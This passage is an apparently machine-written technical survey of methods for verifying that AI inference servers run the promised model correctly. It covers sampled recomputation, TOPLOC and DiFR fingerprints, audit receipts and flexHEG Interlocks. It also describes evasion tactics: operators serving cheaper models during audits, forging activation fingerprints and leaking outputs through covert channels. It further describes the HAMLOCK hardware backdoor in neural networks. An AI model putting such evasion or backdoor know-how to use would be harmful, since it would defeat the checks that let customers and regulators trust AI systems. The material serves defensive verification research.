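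The checker must also compute each layer's input from the previous layer's checked result. Otherwise, the operator could supply the wrong input and the GPU's multiplication would still pass the check. The checker and the GPU exchange over 50 MB for each image that VGG16 classifies, which is why Tramèr and Boneh put them in the same machine. Language models are harder to check because their attention layers multiply data by other data, leaving no fixed matrix to prepare for in advance. These products need either the ordinary check or a secret vector that the checker updates with every token.

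### Chips that compute wrongly without an attacker

Since the 1980s, engineers have caught hardware faults with algorithm-based fault tolerance, a close relative of Freivalds' check. Before multiplying, the program adds a row to A that contains the sum of each column, here (4, 6). It multiplies that row by B and gets (62, 72), which should equal the column sums of C. If the last entry of C comes out as 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73, so the error is in that column. The same test on rows gives 94 instead of 93 for the second row. The two mismatches give the position and size of the error, so the program can repair it by subtracting 1 from that entry.

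A checksum is the secret-vector check with a public vector, (1, 1). An attacker could change 22 and 50 to 23 and 49, which preserves the column sum, and make offsetting changes in the first column to preserve the row sums. A random fault is unlikely to do this. Checksums therefore work well against faulty chips but poorly against the operator, while a secret random vector works against both.

Processors sometimes produce wrong results without any sign from the hardware, a fault that *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as silent data corruption. Memory error correction cannot catch a number that an arithmetic unit got wrong. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy AI workloads can activate hidden defects that a manufacturer's tests would probably miss.

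The best public rates of silent corruption come from training. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions, 1.4% of the unexpected total, to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure equals one event per 144,000 GPU-days, or about one every 49 years for an eight-GPU server.

That average is probably too reassuring, because it includes only the faults that Meta noticed and because faults tend to come from particular defective machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis of Meta's fleet in which about one machine in 1,000 was affected. An operator with such a machine could serve wrong answers repeatedly, while most operators would never see one. The training figures also don't show how often a customer's answer changes. *Exploring Silent Data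 Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that a local fault can seriously corrupt training, but a fault while a model is answering may affect only a few tokens or none.

Software bugs can also make the output wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Every matrix multiplication could have been correct, because the error lay in how the server chose tokens. To catch such a bug, a verifier has to check the whole procedure, including token selection.

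### Recomputing a sample of answers

The most direct check is to run the model again. An auditor with a trusted machine picks some of the operator's outputs at random, recomputes them and compares the results. The auditor needs the weights, so this method suits open models or operators who trust the auditor with a copy.

However, two machines that correctly run the same model on the same input often produce different outputs. The result depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which varies with the type of chip, the software version, how many chips share the model, and how many other requests it is processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can even affect which weights a token uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. On fixed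 hardware, software that always adds in the same order can remove these differences, and the auditor can then require an exact match. Operators who use several kinds of GPU, or their own faster routines, would fail this test even if they were honest.

The auditor can avoid most of the trouble by feeding the prompt and the operator's entire answer to the model at once, instead of generating a new answer, and looking at what the model computes at each position. One changed token then doesn't alter everything that follows. This is also faster, because the GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times, so rechecking 1% of all answers would add about 0.2–0.3% to the total computation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

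### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

*TOPLOC* has the operator save a fingerprint of the activations in the model's last layer along with the answer. Once every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values and their positions, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The operator stores these points compactly as a polynomial that passes through them. The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

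A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues.

| What differed between operator and auditor | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
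|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operator took 0.26 milliseconds per token to produce the fingerprint, and the auditor took 81 milliseconds to check it. The wide gap in the table supports the claim of 100% accuracy, but the authors chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was small, and the authors expect reliable detection only when the operator and auditor use the same hardware and attention software.

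A more basic problem is that the fingerprint shows only that the promised model read the answer. The operator could have a model that is cheaper to run write the answer, then run the promised model over the finished text once and save a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this requires the same computation the operator wanted to avoid. By their figures, though, reading a text is 3 to 5 times more efficient than writing it, so the operator could still save money if the model that wrote the answer were cheap enough to run.

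### DiFR: sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking how the operator chose each token. Many servers add a random number to the model's score for every possible token and pick the highest total. If the operator and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same random numbers. With ℓᵢ for the model's score for token *i*, *T* for the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and *g*ᵢ for the shared random number, both should choose the token with the highest

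*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ.

The auditor measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the auditor's totals are 7.31 for "blue", 7.29 for "grey" and 4.10 for "green". If the operator's answer contains "grey", the gap is 0.02, which rounding can easily explain. A gap of 3.21 for "green" would be suspicious. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest machines.

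Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 UltraChat prompts, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. When machines ran the model as declared, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test distinguished a 4-bit copy of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's working memory of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits. The operator's only extra work is accepting a seed, and the auditor runs the model over each answer once.

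Detection was worse when honest operators could use different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could then no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Someone also has to decide how much variation is acceptable. The main baseline excluded one honest software package because its results differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit setting's did.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed values from inside the model, as *TOPLOC* does. It detected the 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than *TOPLOC*. Because it checks only these internal values, it doesn't need a shared seed, but it also cannot show that the promised model chose the tokens.

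### Checking one path through the network

Both methods require the auditor to own hardware that can run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that an ordinary computer can do.

1. The operator runs the model, records every intermediate value, and sends the answer with the root of a hash tree over those values.
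2. The verifier sends a random number, which selects a path from one output value back to the input, with one value in each layer.
3. The operator reveals the values on the path, all the values that feed into them, and the weights involved. Hash trees show that these match the earlier commitments.
4. The verifier recalculates each value on the path from the values that feed into it.

For Llama 2 7B on an RTX 3090, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 MB. The zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's output on that machine. The faster method gets its speed from checking only a tiny part of the computation, but its proof reveals some of the weights.

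The evidence that one path is enough is experimental. In one experiment, the promised model was the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the substitute was its base version. Their internal values differed in every layer on 25 test sequences, by at least 0.013 on average per layer. In another, researchers tried to forge intermediate values for a false answer, and none of about 3.5 million path tests came closer than 0.373 to the true values. These distances compare a false record with the true model's values, which the verifier does not have. The verifier can only test whether the record is consistent with itself, which is a related but different check. The method would also have to tolerate ordinary rounding differences on other GPUs without accepting differences as small as 0.013.

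Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. If an attacker changes one value in a layer of *N* values, a path detects the change only if it passes through that value, which happens with probability 1/*N*. For a layer of 4,096 values, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths, and at 3.4 MB per path the proof would exceed 40 GB. They leave open the problem of security against an attacker who can change anything in a language model. The check is therefore better suited to catching an operator who runs a different model throughout.

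They also describe a method that requires less computation, for a customer who can use two servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers disagree, the customer compares their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through the half where they first diverge, and repeats this until one step is left. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons, and the customer can calculate the remaining step itself.

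| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator supplies | About 8 bytes per token | Answers made with an agreed seed | A commitment, then about 3.4 MB |
| Verifier needs | The weights and a GPU | The weights, a GPU and the sampling method | A CPU and the commitment to the weights |
| Substitutes tested | Other models, prompts and number formats | 4-bit copies and wrong settings | Related models and forged values |
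| Main gap | A cheap model can write the answer | Honest variation hides small changes | A change to very few values |

### Can these checks catch a substituted model?

Model substitution is a good test case because the operator has a clear financial motive. Cai and colleagues consider four tactics: serving a quantised copy, substituting only some of the time, serving the advertised model during benchmarks, and limiting the information that customers receive.

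The text classifiers failed to detect quantisation, but Token-DiFR detects a 4-bit copy in a few hundred tokens. It can do this even when the text looks ordinary, because a shared seed leaves the operator almost no freedom in choosing the tokens. Without a seed, an operator can sometimes adjust the temperature until the average probability of its tokens looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, a test based on that average dropped to near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

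Methods that average over many answers have more trouble detecting occasional substitution. If the operator swaps the model for a tenth of the answers, the average moves only a tenth as far as it would if all were swapped. An auditor should therefore score long answers one at a time, and sample enough of them that some are likely to be false. The sample must be larger if the test misses some false answers. If the auditor samples 1% of answers and the test catches only half of the false ones it examines, the operator has a 95% chance of being caught after about 600 substitutions, compared with 300 for a test that catches them all.

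Customers now have better tests that don't require the operator's cooperation than those Cai and colleagues examined in 2025. *API-TAIL* scores responses at several temperatures because honest operators may choose different settings. In an audit of 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and it raised false alarms no more than 6.9% of the time at each of 26 honest services. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests an audit will need, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of diverted requests in a benchmark of 16 models. These tests are useful for identifying suspect services, but a false-alarm rate of several per cent is too high to settle a dispute with an operator.

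Benchmark evasion works against any test the operator can recognise. For instance, an auditor can use Token-DiFR without a shared seed by requesting temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely token. A dishonest operator could send those requests to the promised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. To prevent this, the auditor has to choose which answers to check from those given to ordinary customers, after the operator has delivered them.

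### What the operator has to commit to before the sample

Sampling after delivery helps only if the operator cannot change its records once it knows the sample. A workable procedure looks like this.

1. Before the service starts, the operator publishes commitments to the weights and to everything else that determines an answer: the number format, system prompt, adapters, sampling method and permitted tolerance.
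2. Each customer sends a random number with the prompt. The operator derives the seed from this number and the request number by a published rule.
3. With the answer, the operator returns a signed receipt. It contains a hash of the prompt, the customer's number, the seed, the full answer and any fingerprint of intermediate values.
4. At the end of each hour, the operator builds a hash tree over all the receipts and publishes its root.
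5. Only then does the auditor draw the sample. The operator must reveal the chosen records, and a refusal counts as a failure.

The receipts and their published root stop the operator from replacing the answer it served with an honest one recomputed for the auditor, or from pairing an answer with a different prompt. Without the commitment to the system prompt, the operator could explain a strange answer by inventing instructions afterwards. If it could choose the seed later, it could search for one that made the answer of a model requiring less compute look right. Short prompts also need to be hashed with a secret random number, so that others can't identify them by hashing guesses.

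The auditor's result applies to the answers in the tree, which may not be the answers that customers received. Each customer therefore has to hash the text that arrived and check that the receipt is in the tree. For a million answers, the operator can prove that a receipt is in the tree with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the operator or a relay changed the answer in transit, the hash will not match. If the operator leaves false answers out of the tree, the auditor will not see them, but the affected customers will find their receipts missing. Customers and auditors also have to compare roots, or read them from one public log, because the operator could otherwise show each group a different tree. Customers' software would have to run these checks automatically, since few people would do them by hand.

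The records could instead come from a network tap, which makes it harder for the operator to leave requests out. Either way, the auditor sees the prompts it samples, so customers have to consent or the auditor has to work inside a TEE.

The larger the penalty for cheating, the fewer answers an auditor needs to check. *INTELLECT-2* trained a model using untrusted computers, whose operators earned rewards for valid work and lost money if *TOPLOC* checks failed. The operators did not know which results the project would check. If an auditor checks 1% of answers and never misses a false one, cheating loses money on average once the penalty is more than 100 times the saving on each answer. False alarms limit how harsh the penalty can reasonably be. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would produce 100 false accusations in 10,000 checks of honest work, so an auditor should recheck a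 flagged answer on matching hardware before punishing anyone.

This kind of audit finds a false answer only after the customer has received it, perhaps hours later. The audit can still stop an operator who cheats to save money, but by then a customer may have acted on a dangerous answer. To block such an answer before it leaves the server, the checker has to test each multiplication while the model is running, as Slalom's enclave does.

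## Where the checker can sit in the accelerator stack

A checker that blocks false answers has to work in or near the server while the model runs. Its position determines what data it can read, how fast it has to work and whose hardware the verifier has to trust.

From the bottom up, the stack consists of the GPU's fuses and boot ROM, its security processors, the memory controller for its HBM, the arithmetic units, the PCIe and NVLink connections, the network card, the host and the data-centre network. The root of trust is in the fuses and boot ROM, and the security processors extend its checks to later firmware. The TEE spans the GPU's memory, the PCIe connection and a confidential virtual machine on the host. A runtime checker could go at almost any layer above the boot ROM.

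| Position | What a checker can read | What it misses | Data rate | Whom the verifier must trust | Fits existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security processors | GPU memory and settings | Most intermediate results | Low, because the processors are small | GPU vendor | Perhaps, with firmware the vendor signs |
| Memory controller | Each weight as the GPU reads it | What the GPU does with the weight | 3.35 TB/s | GPU vendor and factory | No |
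| Arithmetic units | Inputs and results of each calculation | Changes to the answer afterwards | Above 3.35 TB/s | GPU vendor and factory | No |
| PCIe and NVLink | Data entering and leaving the GPU | Work inside the GPU | 128 GB/s and 900 GB/s | Maker of the checker and its enclosure | With added hardware |
| Network card | Traffic between servers | Traffic inside the server | Up to 100 GB/s | Maker of the card | Yes, by replacing the card |
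| Host | Prompts, answers and commands to the GPU | Work inside the GPU | 128 GB/s per GPU | CPU maker and the host's software | Yes |
| Data-centre network | Requests and answers | Everything that stays inside | Low for text | Maker of the tap and whoever guards it | Yes |

The amount of data falls steeply with distance from the arithmetic units. If a server writes 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it outputs 40 kilobytes a second, about 84 million times less than one H100 can read from its memory. A cheap device can record all of this output, but the recording does not show how the GPUs produced it.

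### Circuits on the accelerator itself

A circuit in the memory controller could check an authentication code on each weight as the GPU reads it, but could not verify that the arithmetic units then use the weight correctly. A circuit beside the arithmetic units, with access to the inputs and result of each multiplication, could verify this using Freivalds' check. It could also read intermediate results that the GPU discards without writing them to memory.

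A checker outside the chip would struggle to get enough data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the H100's peak speed at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, the GPU multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in about 0.56 milliseconds. Copying both matrices and their product over PCIe takes about 3.1 milliseconds, even at one byte per number. An outside checker could therefore receive fewer than one product in five while the model reads a long prompt, however fast it checked them.

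Some of the hardware for an on-chip checker already exists. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores. The GPU System Processor, which uses some of these cores, has access to everything on the GPU. NVIDIA could write firmware that makes the cores read the weights and recompute a few results, but nobody else could, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm what the firmware does, because both the code and the chip are closed.

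Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting the checker in the memory. Manufacturers are trying to put processors in or near HBM stacks, and a checker there could read the weights directly and recompute a fraction of the GPU's results. The same design would suit several makes of accelerator. Current HBM can do little or no programmable computation, so this remains an idea for future chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new circuits to the leading chip designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts, or longer if growth in computing power slows. The advantage is that every new chip would leave the factory with the checker built in, so nobody could divert chips before it was added.

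### The guarantee processor and the Interlock

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed addition to AI chips that would let the chips' owner prove claims about how it used them without revealing its models or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small open-source computer, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and surrounding both with a tamper-proof enclosure.

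Petrie and Aarne call the checker an Interlock when it sits on the chip's main data path, where all data and instructions would have to pass through it.

1. The developer's software declares each operation, for example that one block of memory will hold the product of two others.
2. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result and compares it with what the GPU produced.
3. The Interlock encrypts data that leaves for other GPUs, so that only approved devices can read it. Their Interlocks can confirm where it came from.
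4. The guarantee processor tests the record of operations against an agreed rule and signs a statement that the work complied.

The designers of an Interlock need to know little about the GPU's internal workings, so they can adapt it more easily to other accelerators. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 blocks of arithmetic units on a Blackwell chip. It could then recompute about 0.5% of the GPU's work and have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified about 570 results. With Freivalds' check, it could verify far more of the large multiplications, up to the limit set by the link.

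Two of their estimates look too low for a busy language model. They calculate that encrypting all NVLink traffic takes computation equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity, and encrypting PCIe traffic about 0.5%. But in measurements on Blackwell, NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18%, so the amount of computation is evidently a poor guide to the slowdown.

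For their other estimate, of the record of operations, Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator starts about 10 jobs a second and that each job needs a 1-kilobyte entry. In the Blackwell benchmark described earlier, one test model submitted about 185 jobs in 4.51 milliseconds, or 41,000 a second. At 1 kilobyte per job, one GPU would generate 41 MB of records a second instead of 10 kB. Much of this is repetition that a good format could compress, but the guarantee processor would still have to keep up with the jobs.

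Their most detailed example uses the Interlock to count operations, since some laws and proposed treaties limit the computation used in training. Suppose one GPU performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first GPU adds the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000. To prevent this, each Interlock keeps a separate entry for every GPU that contributed and stores the highest count it has received for each. The entries then add up to the correct 3,000. This total can support a claim about the size of a training run, but it doesn't show that the operations gave correct results.

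An Interlock is useless if the owner can connect another wire to the GPU. The enclosure therefore has to make tampering visible, or respond to it by erasing keys or destroying the chip. In 2025, four devices on sale held the highest rating for physical protection under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips are harder to enclose because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a path for a probe. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

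The owner must also be unable to install firmware that turns off the checks. In this design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if a set number of approved parties have signed it. Under a treaty, those parties could be governments, so no single government could change the rules.

### A modified network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify. Data-centre owners can replace it without changing the GPU, and it already handles traffic between servers. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 processes up to 100 GB a second and includes programmable processors and encryption circuits. There is also a precedent for using network cards for security, since Amazon uses its own Nitro cards to isolate customers' virtual machines from each other.

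The card is well placed to observe a training run on thousands of servers, because their GPUs constantly exchange results over the network. But the server in the example holds all eight GPUs in one machine, so their intermediate results travel over NVLink and never reach the card. The card handles only the weights when they are loaded, the prompt and the answer. If the customer's connection is encrypted as far as the serving program, the card cannot read the prompt or the answer unless the operator supplies the keys.

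A network card can also read GPU memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might fake these reads, because they pass through several components. GPU confidential computing blocks outside devices from reading the GPU's memory, so an operator could not use it together with these reads unless NVIDIA changed its design. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify the whole record if an attacker could fake the memory reads but not the network traffic.

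They estimate that a major outside project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the card proves easy to integrate. They also considered the plug-in management module that replaces the baseboard management controller (BMC) in some newer servers. The module is easier to swap than the card because performance does not depend on it, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

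### Network taps and sampled recomputation

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system in which the verifier trusts none of the operator's chips. The paper concerns an agreement between rival states, so the operator may have its government's help and the verifier may want to steal the operator's secrets. The design separates recording from checking.

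1. The operator places a group of AI servers behind a monitored boundary. A tap on each network link across the boundary copies the traffic and hashes it in fixed groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that operator and verifier receive the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
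3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and states which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching data into an isolated room of computers inside its own facility.
5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the model again. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

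The components that both sides have to trust contain no digital logic. An optical splitter, for instance, can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The operator also uses its own equipment to convert outgoing signals from light to electricity and back, which removes any message that a compromised tap has encoded in the timing or shape of the light pulses.

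Rerunning a large model requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to inspect. Cankaya proposes giving the operator's claimed result to a small trusted device and sending only the inputs to an untrusted accelerator. Because the accelerator does not receive the claimed result, it can produce a matching answer only by doing the calculation.

The comparison has to be exact, because any permitted difference could carry a hidden message. Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the operator records the GPU type, number format, software versions, division of work among GPUs and number of requests in each batch. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay in software for Qwen3 4B, a small model, using a program not yet optimised for speed.

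The taps suit model serving better than training. A self-contained group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model, and the traffic crossing its boundary is mostly text and files. A training run may spread over the whole data centre, so the verifier would have to enclose all of it or tap the much faster links between servers, which carry tables of numbers with little meaning on their own.

A tap cannot detect work whose results stay inside the boundary or leave by another route. For example, the operator could run an undeclared model and transmit its answers by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could still send out about 59 tokens per second, which is enough for a few users but far too little for a large service.

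Banks and stock exchanges already record network traffic with commercial taps, but nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic in the required way. An operator also may not be able to account for all outgoing traffic, which includes remote logins and file transfers as well as the model's answers. The site would also need guards, cameras and inspections to prevent anyone from rewiring the servers. Two governments might demand all of this, but a single customer could hardly do so.

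### Timing puzzles for the GPU

The tests by Monfared and colleagues need no new hardware. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the reply takes. One puzzle is to find a number with a particular kind of hash, another is to work through a long chain of calculations in which each depends on the last, and a third is to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. If another model is using the same parts of the GPU, the reply takes longer.

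On a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU, a language model that filled 9 GB of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than one that filled 2 GB. A verifier could use such delays to notice that a supposedly idle GPU is busy. But the puzzles must run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work.

A fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on that data and a fresh random number. In 550 measurements, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the GPU. Running the model Qwen2.5-72B pushed some of the data off the GPU, which the verifier could detect from the delay.

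This test uses little power and barely slows other work, but it occupies three quarters of the H100's 80 GB of memory, so it suits a GPU that should be idle or running a small model. An operator with a spare H100 might store the data there and answer the test from that GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which distinguishes GPU models but cannot tell two H100s apart.

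The researchers have not set thresholds for real use or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a hidden workload. They also say that the measurements do not prove correct execution. An operator could pass every test and still send the customer a false answer.

### Is a checker on the same chip independent?

A checker beside the arithmetic units has access to the most data, but it would not be independent of the GPU. The same vendor would design both, and the same factory would make them. A design error, a disturbance in the power supply or a deliberate implant could affect both at once, so the checker's approval would add little to the GPU's own claim.

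Let *c* be the probability that whatever made a result wrong also disabled the checker, and let ε be the soundness error of a working checker. The probability of accepting the wrong result is

*c* + (1 − *c*)ε.

As with the risk of a stolen signing key, a smaller ε cannot bring the total below *c*. The value of *c* varies greatly with the cause of the error.

Deliberate implants are the worst case. Cankaya cites a hardware trojan that researchers made by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. It would be very hard to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

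Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor that researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida designed by splitting it between a neural network and an implant in the chip. They altered the weights of at most three neurons so that a trigger, such as a small coloured square in an image, produced unusually high values. One hidden circuit detected these values, and a second added a large number to the score of the class the attacker wanted.

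On the malicious chip, the simplest version misclassified every triggered image in all four datasets. On a clean chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images, so software that looks for backdoors found nothing. Tools that inspect inputs while the model runs did about as well as guessing. In a design study, the circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, which would be hard to notice among normal manufacturing differences.

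Unlike these tools, recomputation compares the result with what the weights should have produced. Suppose the correct scores are 8.1 for "stop sign" and 2.3 for "speed limit", and the hidden circuit adds 20 to the second. A checker that recalculates the last layer gets 2.3 where the chip returned 22.3, and rejects the answer. Checking the weights against a hash that the owner published before sending them to the manufacturer would also reveal the altered neurons.

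But an attacker who controls the factory can also alter an on-chip checker. A few more gates could feed the checker the score from before the 20 was added, or suppress its alarm whenever the trigger appears. Help Net Security describes no such attack, but it would require the same access as HAMLOCK.

An outside checker has to run on a different make of chip, which would not contain the implant. An identical chip from the same factory could produce the same wrong answer, which is a risk for Cankaya's system if the accelerators that repeat the calculation are the same model as the operator's. An outside checker that samples answers is also unlikely to catch an attacker who rarely uses the trigger, whereas an uncompromised on-chip checker could test every answer.

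So far the researchers have tested HAMLOCK only on image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the trigger mechanism to work on language models too, and the group is developing attacks on them. He recommends inspecting finished chips for implants and monitoring models while they run.

An on-chip checker does much better against other causes of error. A hostile driver or serving program cannot rewrite a fixed circuit, so *c* is small if the circuit takes no instructions from that software. The circuit would catch the altered instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library that ruined five image classifiers in the GPUBreach experiments. A separate checker is also unlikely to fail at the same moment as the arithmetic units. The customer in the example mainly needs protection from an operator that does not make chips, so a checker from the GPU's vendor is still useful.

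Designers can also reduce *c*. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, though each extra processor gives an attacker another possible way to sabotage the chip. Another approach is to put a simple checker on a separate chip. TrustGuard, an academic design that Cankaya describes, holds back a processor's output until a small device called a sentry has repeated the processor's arithmetic. The prototype's hardware description is 3,543 lines long, short enough that mathematically proving it correct is realistic. TrustGuard checks ordinary processors, and a version for AI accelerators would have to handle far more arithmetic.

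### What is on sale and what is still a proposal

Much of the hardware in these designs already exists, but for other purposes.

| Status | Examples | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | GPU confidential computing | Firmware, and isolation from the host |
| On sale | Performance counters on the H100 | How much work the GPU reports |
| On sale | Network taps and programmable network cards | Traffic on a link |
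| Research prototype | Slalom | Matrix multiplications, with a CPU enclave as the checker |
| Research prototype | SAGE | Which program runs on the GPU |
| Research prototype | Timing and memory puzzles | Whether the GPU or its memory is busy |
| Research prototype | A flexHEG device that measures power | Rough patterns of activity |
| Proposal | Interlock or modified network card | Declared operations, by sampling |
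| Proposal | Taps with an isolated checking room | Recorded requests and answers, by sampling |

There is no good evidence that any accelerator on sale checks individual computations against committed weights and reports the result to an outside verifier. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Both flexHEGs and tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations were rated "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari reviewed published research, not every vendor's documentation, so a little-known product that does this could exist.

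The H100's counters come closest to a checker. They record operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Monfared and colleagues say a host with administrative control can reset or forge them. Even accurate counters can't show whether an answer is correct, because they give the same totals for right and wrong answers.

Extending the vendors' TEEs is the fastest option, because the hardware is already in data centres and software inside a TEE can record what it ran. Petrie and Aarne think this may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the hardware. In April 2025 they doubted that TEEs would withstand a sophisticated owner with free physical access, and the memory-bus attacks that autumn proved them right. A TEE also does not stop the operator from running other software that keeps no records.

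Separate checkers such as the Interlock could block forbidden work as well as report it, and outsiders could inspect a small open design more easily than a whole GPU. They make most sense for a verifier who can wait several years and has the cooperation of chip makers or data-centre owners. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance, and that the processor is a single point of failure.

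Retrofitted taps best suit governments that would reject each other's chips under any conditions. They work with accelerators already in use, and Cankaya aims for a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, though nobody has measured the cost of a complete system. Like other sampled audits, taps can deter cheating but cannot block an answer.
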